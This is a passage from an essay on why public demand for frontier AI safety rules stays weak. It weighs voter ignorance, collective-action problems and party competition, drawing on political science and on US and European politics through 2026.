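Many political scientists would object that voters can manage with shortcuts. People who know no chemistry still want regulators to test medicines. In a response to Somin's essay in Cato Unbound, the legal scholar Heather Gerken describes David Schleicher's view that voters know one big thing, the basic difference between the two main parties, and that this is enough for national elections.

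The objection seems right about technical knowledge. A voter who wants outside audits of AI companies can choose a candidate without understanding how audits work, as long as she knows which candidate would vote to require them. She could learn that in a minute if a newspaper or campaign group had published it. But the usual shortcuts work poorly for AI. Party labels help only if the parties differ on the issue. Expert advice helps only people who can tell which experts to believe, and Somin notes that people often choose their opinion leaders for entertainment.

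Voters can also reward or punish incumbents for results. Somin points out that they do this unreliably, and have punished incumbents for droughts and shark attacks. Judging by results has a further flaw for frontier AI, because a politician whose rules had prevented a disaster would have no visible result to show voters.

Schleicher himself worries that party labels stop voters from holding state and local officials to account. California and New York have passed frontier AI safety laws while Congress has not, so in the United States party labels are least useful to voters at the state level, where government has done the most to regulate AI safety.

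## The view that too few people gain by organising for safety rules

Even if every American voter understood the FRONTIER Act and wanted Congress to pass it, legislators might hear from very few of them. A campaign for a bill needs people who donate, lobby and volunteer, but the law would protect every supporter equally, whether or not she had helped. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group in this position will do little or nothing for its common interest, even if its members agree completely about what they want.

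### Why large groups stay passive

The argument starts from Olson's definition of a public good as something that cannot feasibly be withheld from anyone in a group once one member has it. National defence is the usual example. Safety rules for frontier AI would also provide a public good, because they would protect even the people who opposed them.

Suppose that a $100 million campaign would raise the chance of passing frontier safety rules by 10 percentage points, and that the rules are worth $10,000 to each of 340 million Americans, as in the earlier voting example. The campaign would be worth $340 billion to the country, 3,400 times its cost. But a supporter who gives $100 pays for only a millionth of it, so she raises the chance of success by one in ten million. Her own expected gain is a tenth of a cent. She and every other potential supporter therefore do better to keep their money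 and hope that others pay.

She might worry that others will follow her example and the campaign will collapse. Olson replied that in a large group nobody would notice her absence. He compared her to a firm in a competitive market. All the firms would profit from a higher price, but a firm that cut its own output would hardly affect the price and would sell less. He also did not think strong feelings would solve the problem. Patriotism is among the strongest political feelings, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

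The argument weakens quickly if people care about strangers, as the similar argument about voting does. In the example, a $100 donation is worth $340,000 to the country, so a supporter has reason to give if she puts even 0.03% as much weight on a stranger's gain as on her own. Olson thought altruism was usually too rare to matter, but he wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. A campaign to prevent a catastrophe may resemble a charity more than a farm lobby. His theory therefore probably explains less about committed activists than about the millions of people who tell pollsters they are worried but do nothing.

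Small groups with large stakes organise much more easily. Suppose five developers would each lose $200 million a year under the rules, and $10 million of lobbying would cut the chance of the rules passing by 10 points. A developer that paid for all of this lobbying would save $20 million a year on average, so it would lobby even if the other four did nothing. Olson called a group like this "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to provide the public good alone, and he called a large, unorganised group "latent". The developers also find it easier to coordinate, since five firms can divide up the work in a phone call, while a group of millions needs staff, an office and a mailing list before it can act. In this example the firms lobby and the public does not, even though the firms stand to lose $1 billion a year and the public stands to gain $3.4 trillion.

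In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) applies this reasoning to the AI industry. He argues that politicians represent those who can deliver votes, whether directly or through donations, organisation or a message that the public likes. The industry gains more of these assets as it grows. Policymakers need time to learn which rules are necessary, and by then the industry may be strong enough to block them. Callander does not test this theoretical argument, but it implies that waiting for the public to organise could make necessary rules harder to pass.

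### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated on a few people or diffuse (spread thinly over nearly everyone). Each combination produces a different kind of politics. The AI examples in the table are not Wilson's.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to nearly everyone |
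|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: AI companies must pay publishers for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: frontier safety rules |
| Costs fall on nearly everyone | Client politics: tax breaks for data centers | Majoritarian politics: tax-funded lessons in using AI |

Wilson thought policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits were hard to pass, because the losers have strong reason to organise and the winners have little. He called their politics "entrepreneurial" because they usually need someone to take up the cause of unorganised people. The standard example is Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked American carmakers. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, the scandal made him famous, and Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966.

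Frontier safety rules fit this part of the table fairly well, but not perfectly. Some of the costs are diffuse, because developers may pass the expense of testing on to customers, and patients lose out if the rules delay a useful medical system. Some of the benefits may also be concentrated. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that AI safety rules are especially prone to "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalitions. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they removed legal competition. Similarly, an established AI company might welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

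If so, the collective-action problem is less severe than it looks, because part of the industry would help pay for the campaign. The public might get worse rules as a result. A threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by exempting small developers, but it also puts nearly all the cost on the companies with the most money to spend on lobbying.

### Whether voters reward prevention

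Even a politician who wants to act for an unorganised public needs some reward for it, and evidence from natural disasters suggests that she may not get one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,000 counties across the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how two kinds of federal spending in each county over the previous three years affected the vote share of the president's party: disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the result.

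When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the top of the 95% confidence interval was about a seventh of the estimate for relief.

Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in the next election cycle alone and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for past projects, and the next project might be less valuable. Still, the government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, as one would expect if politicians respond to votes.

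Healy and Malhotra divided disaster relief into payments to individuals and spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments to individuals won votes. This is consistent with Olson's emphasis on private rewards. Healy and Malhotra could not usefully run the same test on preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals.

Voters may nevertheless value prevention more than these results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. Of these, 69% said the government should prioritise disaster prevention and 20% said relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase disaster spending, and some of whom had declined to. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing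 relief spending. In actual general elections between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them.

Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because they never hear about it, while relief follows a disaster already in the news. Another study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), also concluded that people oppose such spending because they lack information about its advantages or are misinformed about them, not because they lack personal experience of disasters. These findings favour the information view, but people lose nothing by rating an imaginary governor generously. The ballot measures are stronger evidence that voters like prevention, though they do not contradict Olson, because the legislature had already done the organising and voters only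 had to mark a ballot.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

Safety rules for frontier AI have the same political weakness as flood defences, because people don't notice when they work and no one receives money from them. In some ways AI rules are harder to win support for, since a town can at least learn from its last flood. Relief after a disaster also cannot replace prevention if the disaster is human extinction.

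In other respects, it should be easier to win support for AI rules. A levee costs taxpayers money, while most of the direct cost of testing and audits would fall on developers. A new law is also more visible than a line in a budget, and its sponsor can publicise it. Healy and Malhotra note that the government invested heavily in airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that this is a kind of prevention people can see. Audits of AI models are not visible to the public, so a politician would have to work harder to get credit for them.

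An AI accident might make voters care about prevention, but perhaps not for long. Healy and Malhotra cite surveys in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the fall is because the first survey let people name two priorities, but a drop this large probably reflects a real loss of interest.

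### When other countries share the benefit

An AI catastrophe could cross borders, so safety is a global public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies pay for safety measures themselves but cannot capture all the benefits, and that governments, like companies, may underinvest because they can rely on the efforts of others. Olson similarly argued in an appendix he added in 1971 that governments tend to ignore benefits outside their borders, and so provide too little of anything whose benefits spill over. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that considered only their safety could ignore most of its rules' benefits.

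A large country may still find it worthwhile to act alone. The United States is home to several of the leading developers, so its rules would cover much of the risk to its own citizens. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could be a privileged group in Olson's sense, and might out of self-interest set safety standards that also protect everyone else. But they add that if these powers act separately, they could intensify a race between them.

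This problem is more serious for some rules than for others. If American developers publish a better method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model, other countries can use it, and it remains useful whatever China does. But if American developers delay a dangerous model by six months, a Chinese company may release a similar one in the meantime, and the delay will have achieved little. An American who expects this has less reason to demand strict rules, however much she fears AI. She is neither ignorant of the risk nor free-riding, and she may be willing to bear her share of the burden as long as China does the same. In that case, a treaty would do more to win her support than information about AI risk.

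Most voters seem willing to accept the risk, raised by Trump and Senator Ted Cruz among others, that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the firm had found a majority in each party for stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Most of the same voters also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down.

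These polls probably make the choice too easy. They present a choice between safety and national advantage, and many people would choose safety. The more serious objection to strict American rules is that they might give up the country's lead without making anyone safer, because the danger would come from a Chinese model instead. Pollsters could well find less support if they raised that possibility with voters.

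### How diffuse interests have organised anyway

Olson tried to explain how large groups sometimes do organise. His main answer was "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union can make membership a condition of the job. A conservation group can send its members a calendar of nature photos, to use Philanthropy Daily's example. But by Olson's definition, a selective incentive must be worth more to the member than her share of the cost. A $5 calendar cannot explain a $50 subscription, so most members of such groups must have other reasons for joining, such as conviction or friendship.

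Many people already belong to unions, churches and professional associations, which were organised for other purposes but could take up AI safety with little extra effort. Olson thought that most large lobbies gained their political strength as a by-product of the services they offered members. But existing organisations will probably begin with the issues closest to their members, and a union has more reason to fight over layoffs than over tests for bioweapon risks.

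A rich donor can avoid the problem by paying for the campaign herself. In the earlier example, spending $100 million to raise the rules' chances by 10 percentage points is worthwhile only if she values them at more than $1 billion. Few people have that much at stake personally, but a wealthy altruist might well value the rules that highly. The political scientist Jack Walker, who surveyed American interest groups in the early 1980s, found that most citizens' groups had started with money from patrons such as foundations and wealthy individuals. Patrons can pay for staff, research and advertising, but they cannot supply thousands of voters who will punish a legislator. Opponents can also cite a patron's funding as evidence that the public does not care.

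Politicians may also do the organising themselves. The economist Richard Wagner argued against Olson that politicians seeking votes will propose measures for people who have no lobby, because those people can still vote. Olson accepted this but thought that organised groups would keep a large advantage. California and New York have passed frontier AI safety laws, which is some evidence for Wagner's view.

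Past movements are probably the best reason to doubt that diffuse interests always lose. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and by the end of the year Congress had passed a much stronger Clean Air Act almost unanimously, even though cleaner air is a public good and powerful industries had to pay for it. The nuclear freeze campaign had a more mixed record. Roughly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives endorsed a freeze the following year, but the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted one. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, though how much credit the movement deserves is still disputed.

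These examples show that movements can overcome Olson's obstacles, but not how often they do, because people forget the causes that nobody organised. The successful movements could also point to harms the public already knew about, which AI campaigners mostly cannot. City dwellers could see and smell smog, and people knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima.

### What this view predicts

Learning about AI risk should make people more worried whether the main obstacle is ignorance or the collective-action problem. It should also make them more willing to act if the obstacle is ignorance, but if it is the collective-action problem, they should still leave the work to others. An experiment could test this by informing some participants about AI risk, asking everyone whether they support frontier safety rules, and then letting them give part of their payment to a group that campaigns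 for such rules. Informed participants should be more supportive under either explanation, but they should donate more only if ignorance is the main obstacle.

The collective-action view also predicts that people will do more when helping takes less time or money, or becomes more rewarding, even if they learn nothing new about AI. And it predicts that people with a concentrated stake will organise first. The neighbours of a proposed data center should act sooner than people who fear a global catastrophe, even if the second group knows more about AI and believes it has more to lose.

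Free-riding does not explain well how people vote once they are in the polling booth. Choosing a candidate who supports mandatory testing takes no more effort than choosing an opponent, so a voter saves no effort by leaving the issue to others. A voter who ignores the issue may care more about prices, may not know where the candidates stand, or may find that neither has taken a position.

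## The view that parties do not offer voters a choice

A voter who wants mandatory testing of AI models can vote for it only if one candidate supports testing and another doesn't. Demand for frontier safety rules could therefore look weak when the parties take the same position, even if many voters are ready to vote for such rules.

*The Semisovereign People* (1960), by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, makes the classic case for looking at parties first. A society has far more potential conflicts than its politics has room for, so politicians and interest groups compete to decide which ones the public will argue about. Schattschneider thought that choosing the conflicts gave them more power than winning the arguments did. He called the public "semisovereign" because it can only choose among options that others have prepared. He also noticed that the side winning a private dispute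 prefers to keep it private, while the losing side has reason to draw more people in. AI companies that are content with voluntary rules have little to gain from a national debate about those rules.

Parties have their own reason to avoid new issues, because a new issue could drive away some of their supporters. People who support the same party because they agree about taxes and welfare may disagree about almost anything else. Party leaders may therefore neglect an issue even when most voters would like them to take it up.

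### How parties take up new issues

In John Petrocik's theory of *issue ownership* (1996), a party owns an issue when it has a reputation for handling it better than its rivals. American voters have long trusted Democrats more on social welfare and Republicans more on crime and defence. Petrocik argued that candidates try to make an election about the issues their party owns, because this is easier than changing voters' minds. A party can also gain a temporary advantage, which he called a "lease", when its rival handles a problem badly in office.

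In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson described how the two American parties came to differ on race. Until the early 1960s, Republicans in Congress were at least as supportive of civil rights as Democrats. Then a Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and his Republican opponent in that year's election, Barry Goldwater, voted against it in the Senate. Politicians moved first and party activists followed. Ordinary voters gradually noticed the difference, and some changed parties. Carmines and Stimson stressed that most new issues never change the parties and their voters in this way.

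Catherine De Vries and Sara Hobolt argued in *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020) that the parties that would want to disrupt party competition in this way are "challenger" parties, which have never been in government and so have few supporters to lose. These parties look for an issue that divides the supporters of the established parties, as membership of the European Union did in many countries. They also prefer issues on which the established parties cannot easily copy them. The United States has only two large parties, so the nearest equivalent is a politician who challenges the leaders of his own side, such as Bernie Sanders.

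### When a new issue wins votes

A simple formula combines these ideas. Suppose party A takes a position on a new issue and party B takes the opposite one. A's net gain in votes is

B × b × t − A × a × u

where A and B are the shares of the electorate that support each party, b is the fraction of B's supporters who prefer A's position, and t is the fraction of those people who would switch to A because of it. In the same way, a is the fraction of A's own supporters who dislike its position, and u is the fraction of those who would leave for B. A therefore does well if its own side is united, the other side is divided, and the other side's dissenters trust A enough to switch.

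To see how much trust matters, suppose that parties A and B each have half the electorate, that half of B's supporters prefer A's position, and that a fifth of A's supporters dislike it. If 10% of each of these groups switch parties, A gains 2.5% of the electorate and loses 1%. But if the B supporters who prefer A's position doubt that A means what it says, and only 3% of them switch, A gains 0.75% and still loses 1%, so it ends up worse off even though 65% of voters agree with it.

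The formula leaves out donors and people who would otherwise not vote. It also assumes that B keeps its position. If B copied A, nobody would have a reason to switch, and A would have wasted its advertising money. AI safety campaigners would welcome this because both parties would then support the rules, but it gives a party that mainly wants to win a reason not to propose them.

### Whether American parties would gain from raising AI

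Democratic voters are more united about AI than Republican voters. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, described in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20% positively, while Republicans were evenly split at 33% each. Scripps News reports that in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

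A Democratic campaign to slow AI down would therefore please most Democrats and about half of Republicans. If the parties are the same size, the Democrats would gain more voters than they lost as long as a Republican who agreed with them was more than half as likely to switch parties as a Democrat who disagreed. A Republican campaign to speed AI up looks much less promising, because it would offend about half of Republicans and attract few Democrats.

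Democratic politicians are less united than their voters. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. It classed nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical of AI and nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive. The first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but when the reporter asked members whether they agreed with their classification, anxious press officers called to say their bosses' views were more nuanced. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as more positive. NOTUS suggests that Democrats hesitate partly because they need donations from the industry and partly because some fear falling behind China.

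NOTUS admits that its method was subjective, and a different method produced a different result. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rated every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) in five areas. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Members who had said little about AI may have received middling scores and pulled the averages together, whereas NOTUS left such members out. A member may also dislike the AI industry in general and have no firm view on audits. If the scorecard is roughly right, voters could infer something about a candidate's views on data centers from the candidate's party, but very little about the candidate's views on frontier safety rules.

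*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports something similar. Its author had AI models collect and score statements by members of Congress, and found only about 20 members, from both parties, who take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Most of those with the greatest fear of extinction were Democrats. The scores are noisy, and may be less informative than the fact that the search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members.

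Voters do not clearly trust the Democrats more than the Republicans on AI. In the NBC poll, 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, while 33% said neither party was doing a good job and 24% said they were about the same. Seven months later, about four in ten adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, leaving about two in ten for each party. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

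In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. According to Petrocik's theory, that disapproval of a Republican president should have given the Democrats a lease on the issue, but most of those adults did not conclude that Democrats would do better. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by the pollsters' reporter, was frustrated with Trump's opposition to regulation but thought Democrats would probably just talk about it. She wanted to see somebody do something first. If many voters are like her, a party cannot win their trust with promises alone, and may have to pass a law before it gets any votes for supporting one.

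Bill McInturff, a Republican who helped conduct the NBC poll, called the issue "up for grabs". He may be right, but a party that tries to claim the issue has to accept an early disadvantage for an uncertain reward.

### What the American parties have offered

For several years the two parties differed little on AI. In 2024 the House had an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who agreed on 85 recommendations. This cooperation may have been good for policy, but it gave voters no reason to prefer one party over the other on AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the bipartisanship ended after Trump chose a hands-off approach at the start of his second term.

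The clearest conflict of 2025 was among Republicans. House Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders such as Steve Scalise still wanted to restrict state laws, while Republicans who believe in states' rights opposed them. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for traditional families, pointed out that conservative states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had been among the most active in regulating AI companies.

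Democratic leaders were slow to take advantage of divisions among Republicans. When Republicans tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, avoided taking a position and said the matter had not yet reached the leadership. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that opposed blocking the laws. Among those polled, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less inclined to support a Democrat in Congress who backed a bill to block them.

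Such questions exaggerate the danger to a politician, because a respondent can express disapproval without giving anything up. A Democrat who is angry with Jeffries also has no obvious alternative, since the Republican on her ballot may well support the ban. Unless she stays at home or votes for someone else in a primary, Jeffries can ignore her, which is the situation Schattschneider described. The independents are a greater threat to him, though many of them may not have known about the ban.

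The boldest proposals came from the left of the party. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new data centers until Congress passed national safeguards for AI. Sanders also told NPR that he wants to ban superintelligence (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Few Democrats have gone as far. The FRONTIER Act was more moderate, but according to WYSO, the leaders of both parties showed little interest in it or similar efforts.

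By September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had warned about the speed of development, the party leaders in the House disagreed in public. Jeffries called for Congress to act immediately to slow development. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Voters therefore had a real choice about whether the government should act, but much less of one about what it should do, because the Democrats had no agreed bill and, as WYSO reports, seemed content to wait until they controlled at least one chamber.

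Voters who cared about data centers had more basis for choosing between the parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* names Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who won after using voters' unease about data centers against Republicans.

Since the election, the Democrats have promised much more. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their aides described plans for many AI bills. Lori Trahan intends to propose that independent experts test leading models against formal safety standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Plan Strict New Laws for the Tech Sector*. But Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said protecting people from higher energy costs was a top priority, which suggests that he expects more credit for lower energy bills than for safety testing.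 Senator John Hickenlooper is more optimistic about safety as a political issue. In a letter quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, he called the next two years an "audition" in which Democrats could show they can deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety.

Some Republicans are also moving toward regulation. According to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, Josh Hawley became the most senior Republican to back a national moratorium on data centers. Senator Ted Cruz, who has opposed most AI regulation, told AP that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. Florida's Republican governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules even though an anti-regulation super PAC had paid for ads supporting him. If more Republicans follow, the two parties could agree on frontier safety rules, in which case voters would have less of a choice but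 the rules might well be adopted.

### What European parties have offered

No European party seems to have specialised in AI so far, even though most European countries have more parties than the United States. Goldmann and Weissenbach (2025), in *New Issue, Old Topics?*, read the manifestos of major parties for the 2024 European elections, including national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, and interviewed members of the European Parliament. They found that AI was not a prominent campaign issue. Left-leaning parties wrote about regulation and effects on society, while right-leaning parties wrote about economic opportunities, and nearly all endorsed principles such as ethics and transparency.

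AI therefore fitted into the existing contest between left and right, which makes it a poor issue for a challenger. To split its rivals' support, a party needs an issue that divides their voters, and a general commitment to ethical AI does not divide them. The European Parliament had also approved the AI Act three months before the election. The EU passed one of the world's most demanding AI laws without making it a major election issue, so party competition cannot be a precondition for regulation.

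The Dutch election of 2023 was similar. *AI governance in the spotlight*, an analysis of every party's manifesto, found that most placed little emphasis on AI and that most of the proposals responded to problems that had already occurred. The Netherlands had good reason to focus on past problems, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. But parties that write policies only after a scandal will have little to say about disasters that have never happened.

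British voters had the clearest choice. Tucker, in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, compared the manifestos for the 2024 general election and found AI in nearly all of them, though it had been almost absent from the 2019 manifestos. Labour promised robust regulation of the companies with the most powerful models, which is close to promising frontier safety rules. The Greens and Liberal Democrats preferred to regulate within European and international frameworks, the Conservatives emphasised innovation, and Reform UK did not mention AI. Labour won a large majority, but there is little reason to think this pledge helped. Tucker thought AI was unlikely to be a priority for voters.

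Voters may find promises of this kind hard to notice because they are scattered. Koenig (2025), in *AI in party competition*, asks whether AI is a distinct political issue, since it is spread over many established policy areas. A manifesto may put cancer diagnosis under health, deepfakes under crime and frontier models under industry. A reader could finish it without realising that the party had an AI policy, let alone comparing it with other parties' policies.

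### Whether parties are silent because voters do not care

The parties' silence on AI could be a result of weak public demand rather than a cause of it. Party strategists can see in polls that almost nobody names AI as the top issue, so a party that ignores the subject is doing what its voters want. If weak demand explains the silence, persuading politicians to talk about frontier safety rules would change little, because the public would not be listening.

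The British case partly supports this objection, since Labour offered frontier safety rules and voters do not seem to have paid much attention. But a sentence in a manifesto is a weak test, because Labour did not build its campaign around AI and voters who never heard of the pledge could not respond to it.

The data center issue is better evidence that politicians follow voters. Newsweek reports that candidates talked about it more as the public grew more concerned. Seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their own community when Gallup asked in May 2026, months before most of the campaigning.

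The recent moves on frontier AI fit the objection less well. Jeffries hardened his position after warnings from the industry, and there is no sign that AI safety had suddenly become voters' main concern. Democratic leaders then made AI a priority for 2027 after an election that AI probably did not decide. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But he thinks the result makes strong frontier legislation much more likely, because a large Democratic majority would need only a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. His forecast may be too optimistic, since Trump could still veto a bill. If a law does pass, it will be mainly because voters were angry about other things.

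Politicians may be acting early because they expect demand to grow, so the order of events can't show whether party attention causes public demand or the reverse. Each probably affects the other, since parties stay quiet when they see little public interest, and their silence keeps interest low. In that case, an accident or an ambitious senator could start both rising. Experiments that randomly assign which voters hear a politician's message about AI are a better way to separate the two effects.

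Anyone who holds the parties-first view also has to explain why politicians would pass up so many votes. The most likely answer is that Democrats didn't expect voters to trust them on AI, and Republicans couldn't follow their own voters without opposing Trump. These obstacles were real but could have been overcome, and they explain the parties' silence in 2025 better than their silence in late 2026.

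### The case for keeping safety policy out of campaigns

Some people who want frontier safety rules do not want parties to compete over them. Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, the outcome depends on how the public feels about other things, such as the economy, Trump or big technology companies. Politicians attach AI to causes they already had. Sanders has spent his career fighting corporations, so he treats AI as another case of corporate power. His success will depend more on what voters think of democratic socialism than on the quality of his AI policy.

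Leicht thinks prominence helps block a law. The opponents who defeated the ban on state AI laws ranged from Nashville artists to people who feared that AI would destroy humanity and appeared on the show of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. They only had to agree that they disliked the ban. Writing a law is harder, and the coalition has little idea what it would put in one.

A rough version of some policies may still be an improvement, but Leicht believes that frontier safety rules need more precision and that a clumsy version could do more harm than good. For instance, strict limits on releasing models might lead companies to use their most powerful systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He calls the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". He would prefer that experts from industry and the safety movement work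 out a compromise with legislators before the issue becomes prominent, and even use their political money to keep the issue out of public attention.

An obvious objection is that this denies the public a say in a decision that could affect everybody's survival. Leicht says this worries him too, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, and that voters can judge the result afterwards. He wants to give the representatives until at least the next presidential election.

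That is a reasonable defence of delay in general, since voters delegate most decisions in this way. It is weaker here because voters can judge a record only if they know about it, and the plan is to keep the subject out of the news. The lack of coverage would benefit legislators who did nothing about frontier AI as well as those who passed a careful law.

Quiet negotiations also tend to favour business. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan, found that managers usually got their way as long as the public paid little attention. Leicht answers that AI companies should compromise now because they will face something worse if populists take over the issue. He also thinks that the safety movement has enough money and expertise to negotiate as an equal. But the companies will take the threat seriously only if somebody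 looks able to carry it out, so his negotiators may depend on the noisy campaigners he criticises.

### A party for AI safety

If the existing parties will not offer a choice, supporters of safety rules could found a party that does. A few advocates have proposed a centrist party with AI safety as one of its main commitments. Such a party could influence policy without winning elections. UKIP, which campaigned to take Britain out of the European Union, had no members in the House of Commons when David Cameron promised a referendum on leaving in 2013. He did so partly because UKIP was taking votes from his Conservatives.

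American elections make this strategy riskier, because the candidate with the most votes usually wins the seat. Suppose a Democrat who supports mandatory testing leads a Republican who opposes it by 51% to 49%. If an AI safety candidate takes three points from the Democrat and none from the Republican, the Republican wins. The threat of losing those votes might push the Democrat to promise more, but it gives the Republican no reason to promise anything. A new party would also need positions on abortion, taxes and other issues, and each position would drive away some people who agreed with it about AI.

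Joining an existing party looks more promising than starting a new one. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, both won House seats as Democrats in 2026 with help from a pro-regulation super PAC, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Supporters of a new party object that primaries reward candidates who please their party's base. That may be a real obstacle for a centrist, but Rutinel and Wiener, two of the best-known legislators to write AI laws, overcame it.

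The idea makes more sense in a country like the Netherlands, where a party needs only about 0.7% of the national vote to win a seat in parliament. The Party for the Animals entered parliament in 2006 with less than 2% of the vote and has held seats ever since.

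## Does information about AI risk raise demand for rules?

If ignorance keeps demand for frontier safety rules weak, people who learn more about AI risk should support the rules more strongly, give them more weight, or do more to get them passed. Many people don't know how chatbots work. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and rewarded them for correct answers. Only 24% of the control group correctly answered that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options.

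Raising support for a rule affects politicians differently from raising its priority among voters. In the earlier example, where 2% of supporters and 8% of opponents would switch their vote over the rules, a legislator who backs them loses a net 1% of the electorate even though 70% of voters agree with her. If an information campaign raised support to 75% and changed nothing else, she would still lose 0.5%. If it left support at 70% but doubled the share of supporters who would switch, she would gain 0.4%. Most experiments on AI have tested for changes in support rather than priority.

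### Beliefs move more than support for rules

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, and the fifth read nothing. The text was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI uses as much energy as whole countries), and came from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of about 42 in the group that read nothing. The positive texts improved views of AI's impact by about 21 points. Support for regulation was 4.2 points lower among people who read them, but this difference was not statistically significant,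 although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. It made little difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

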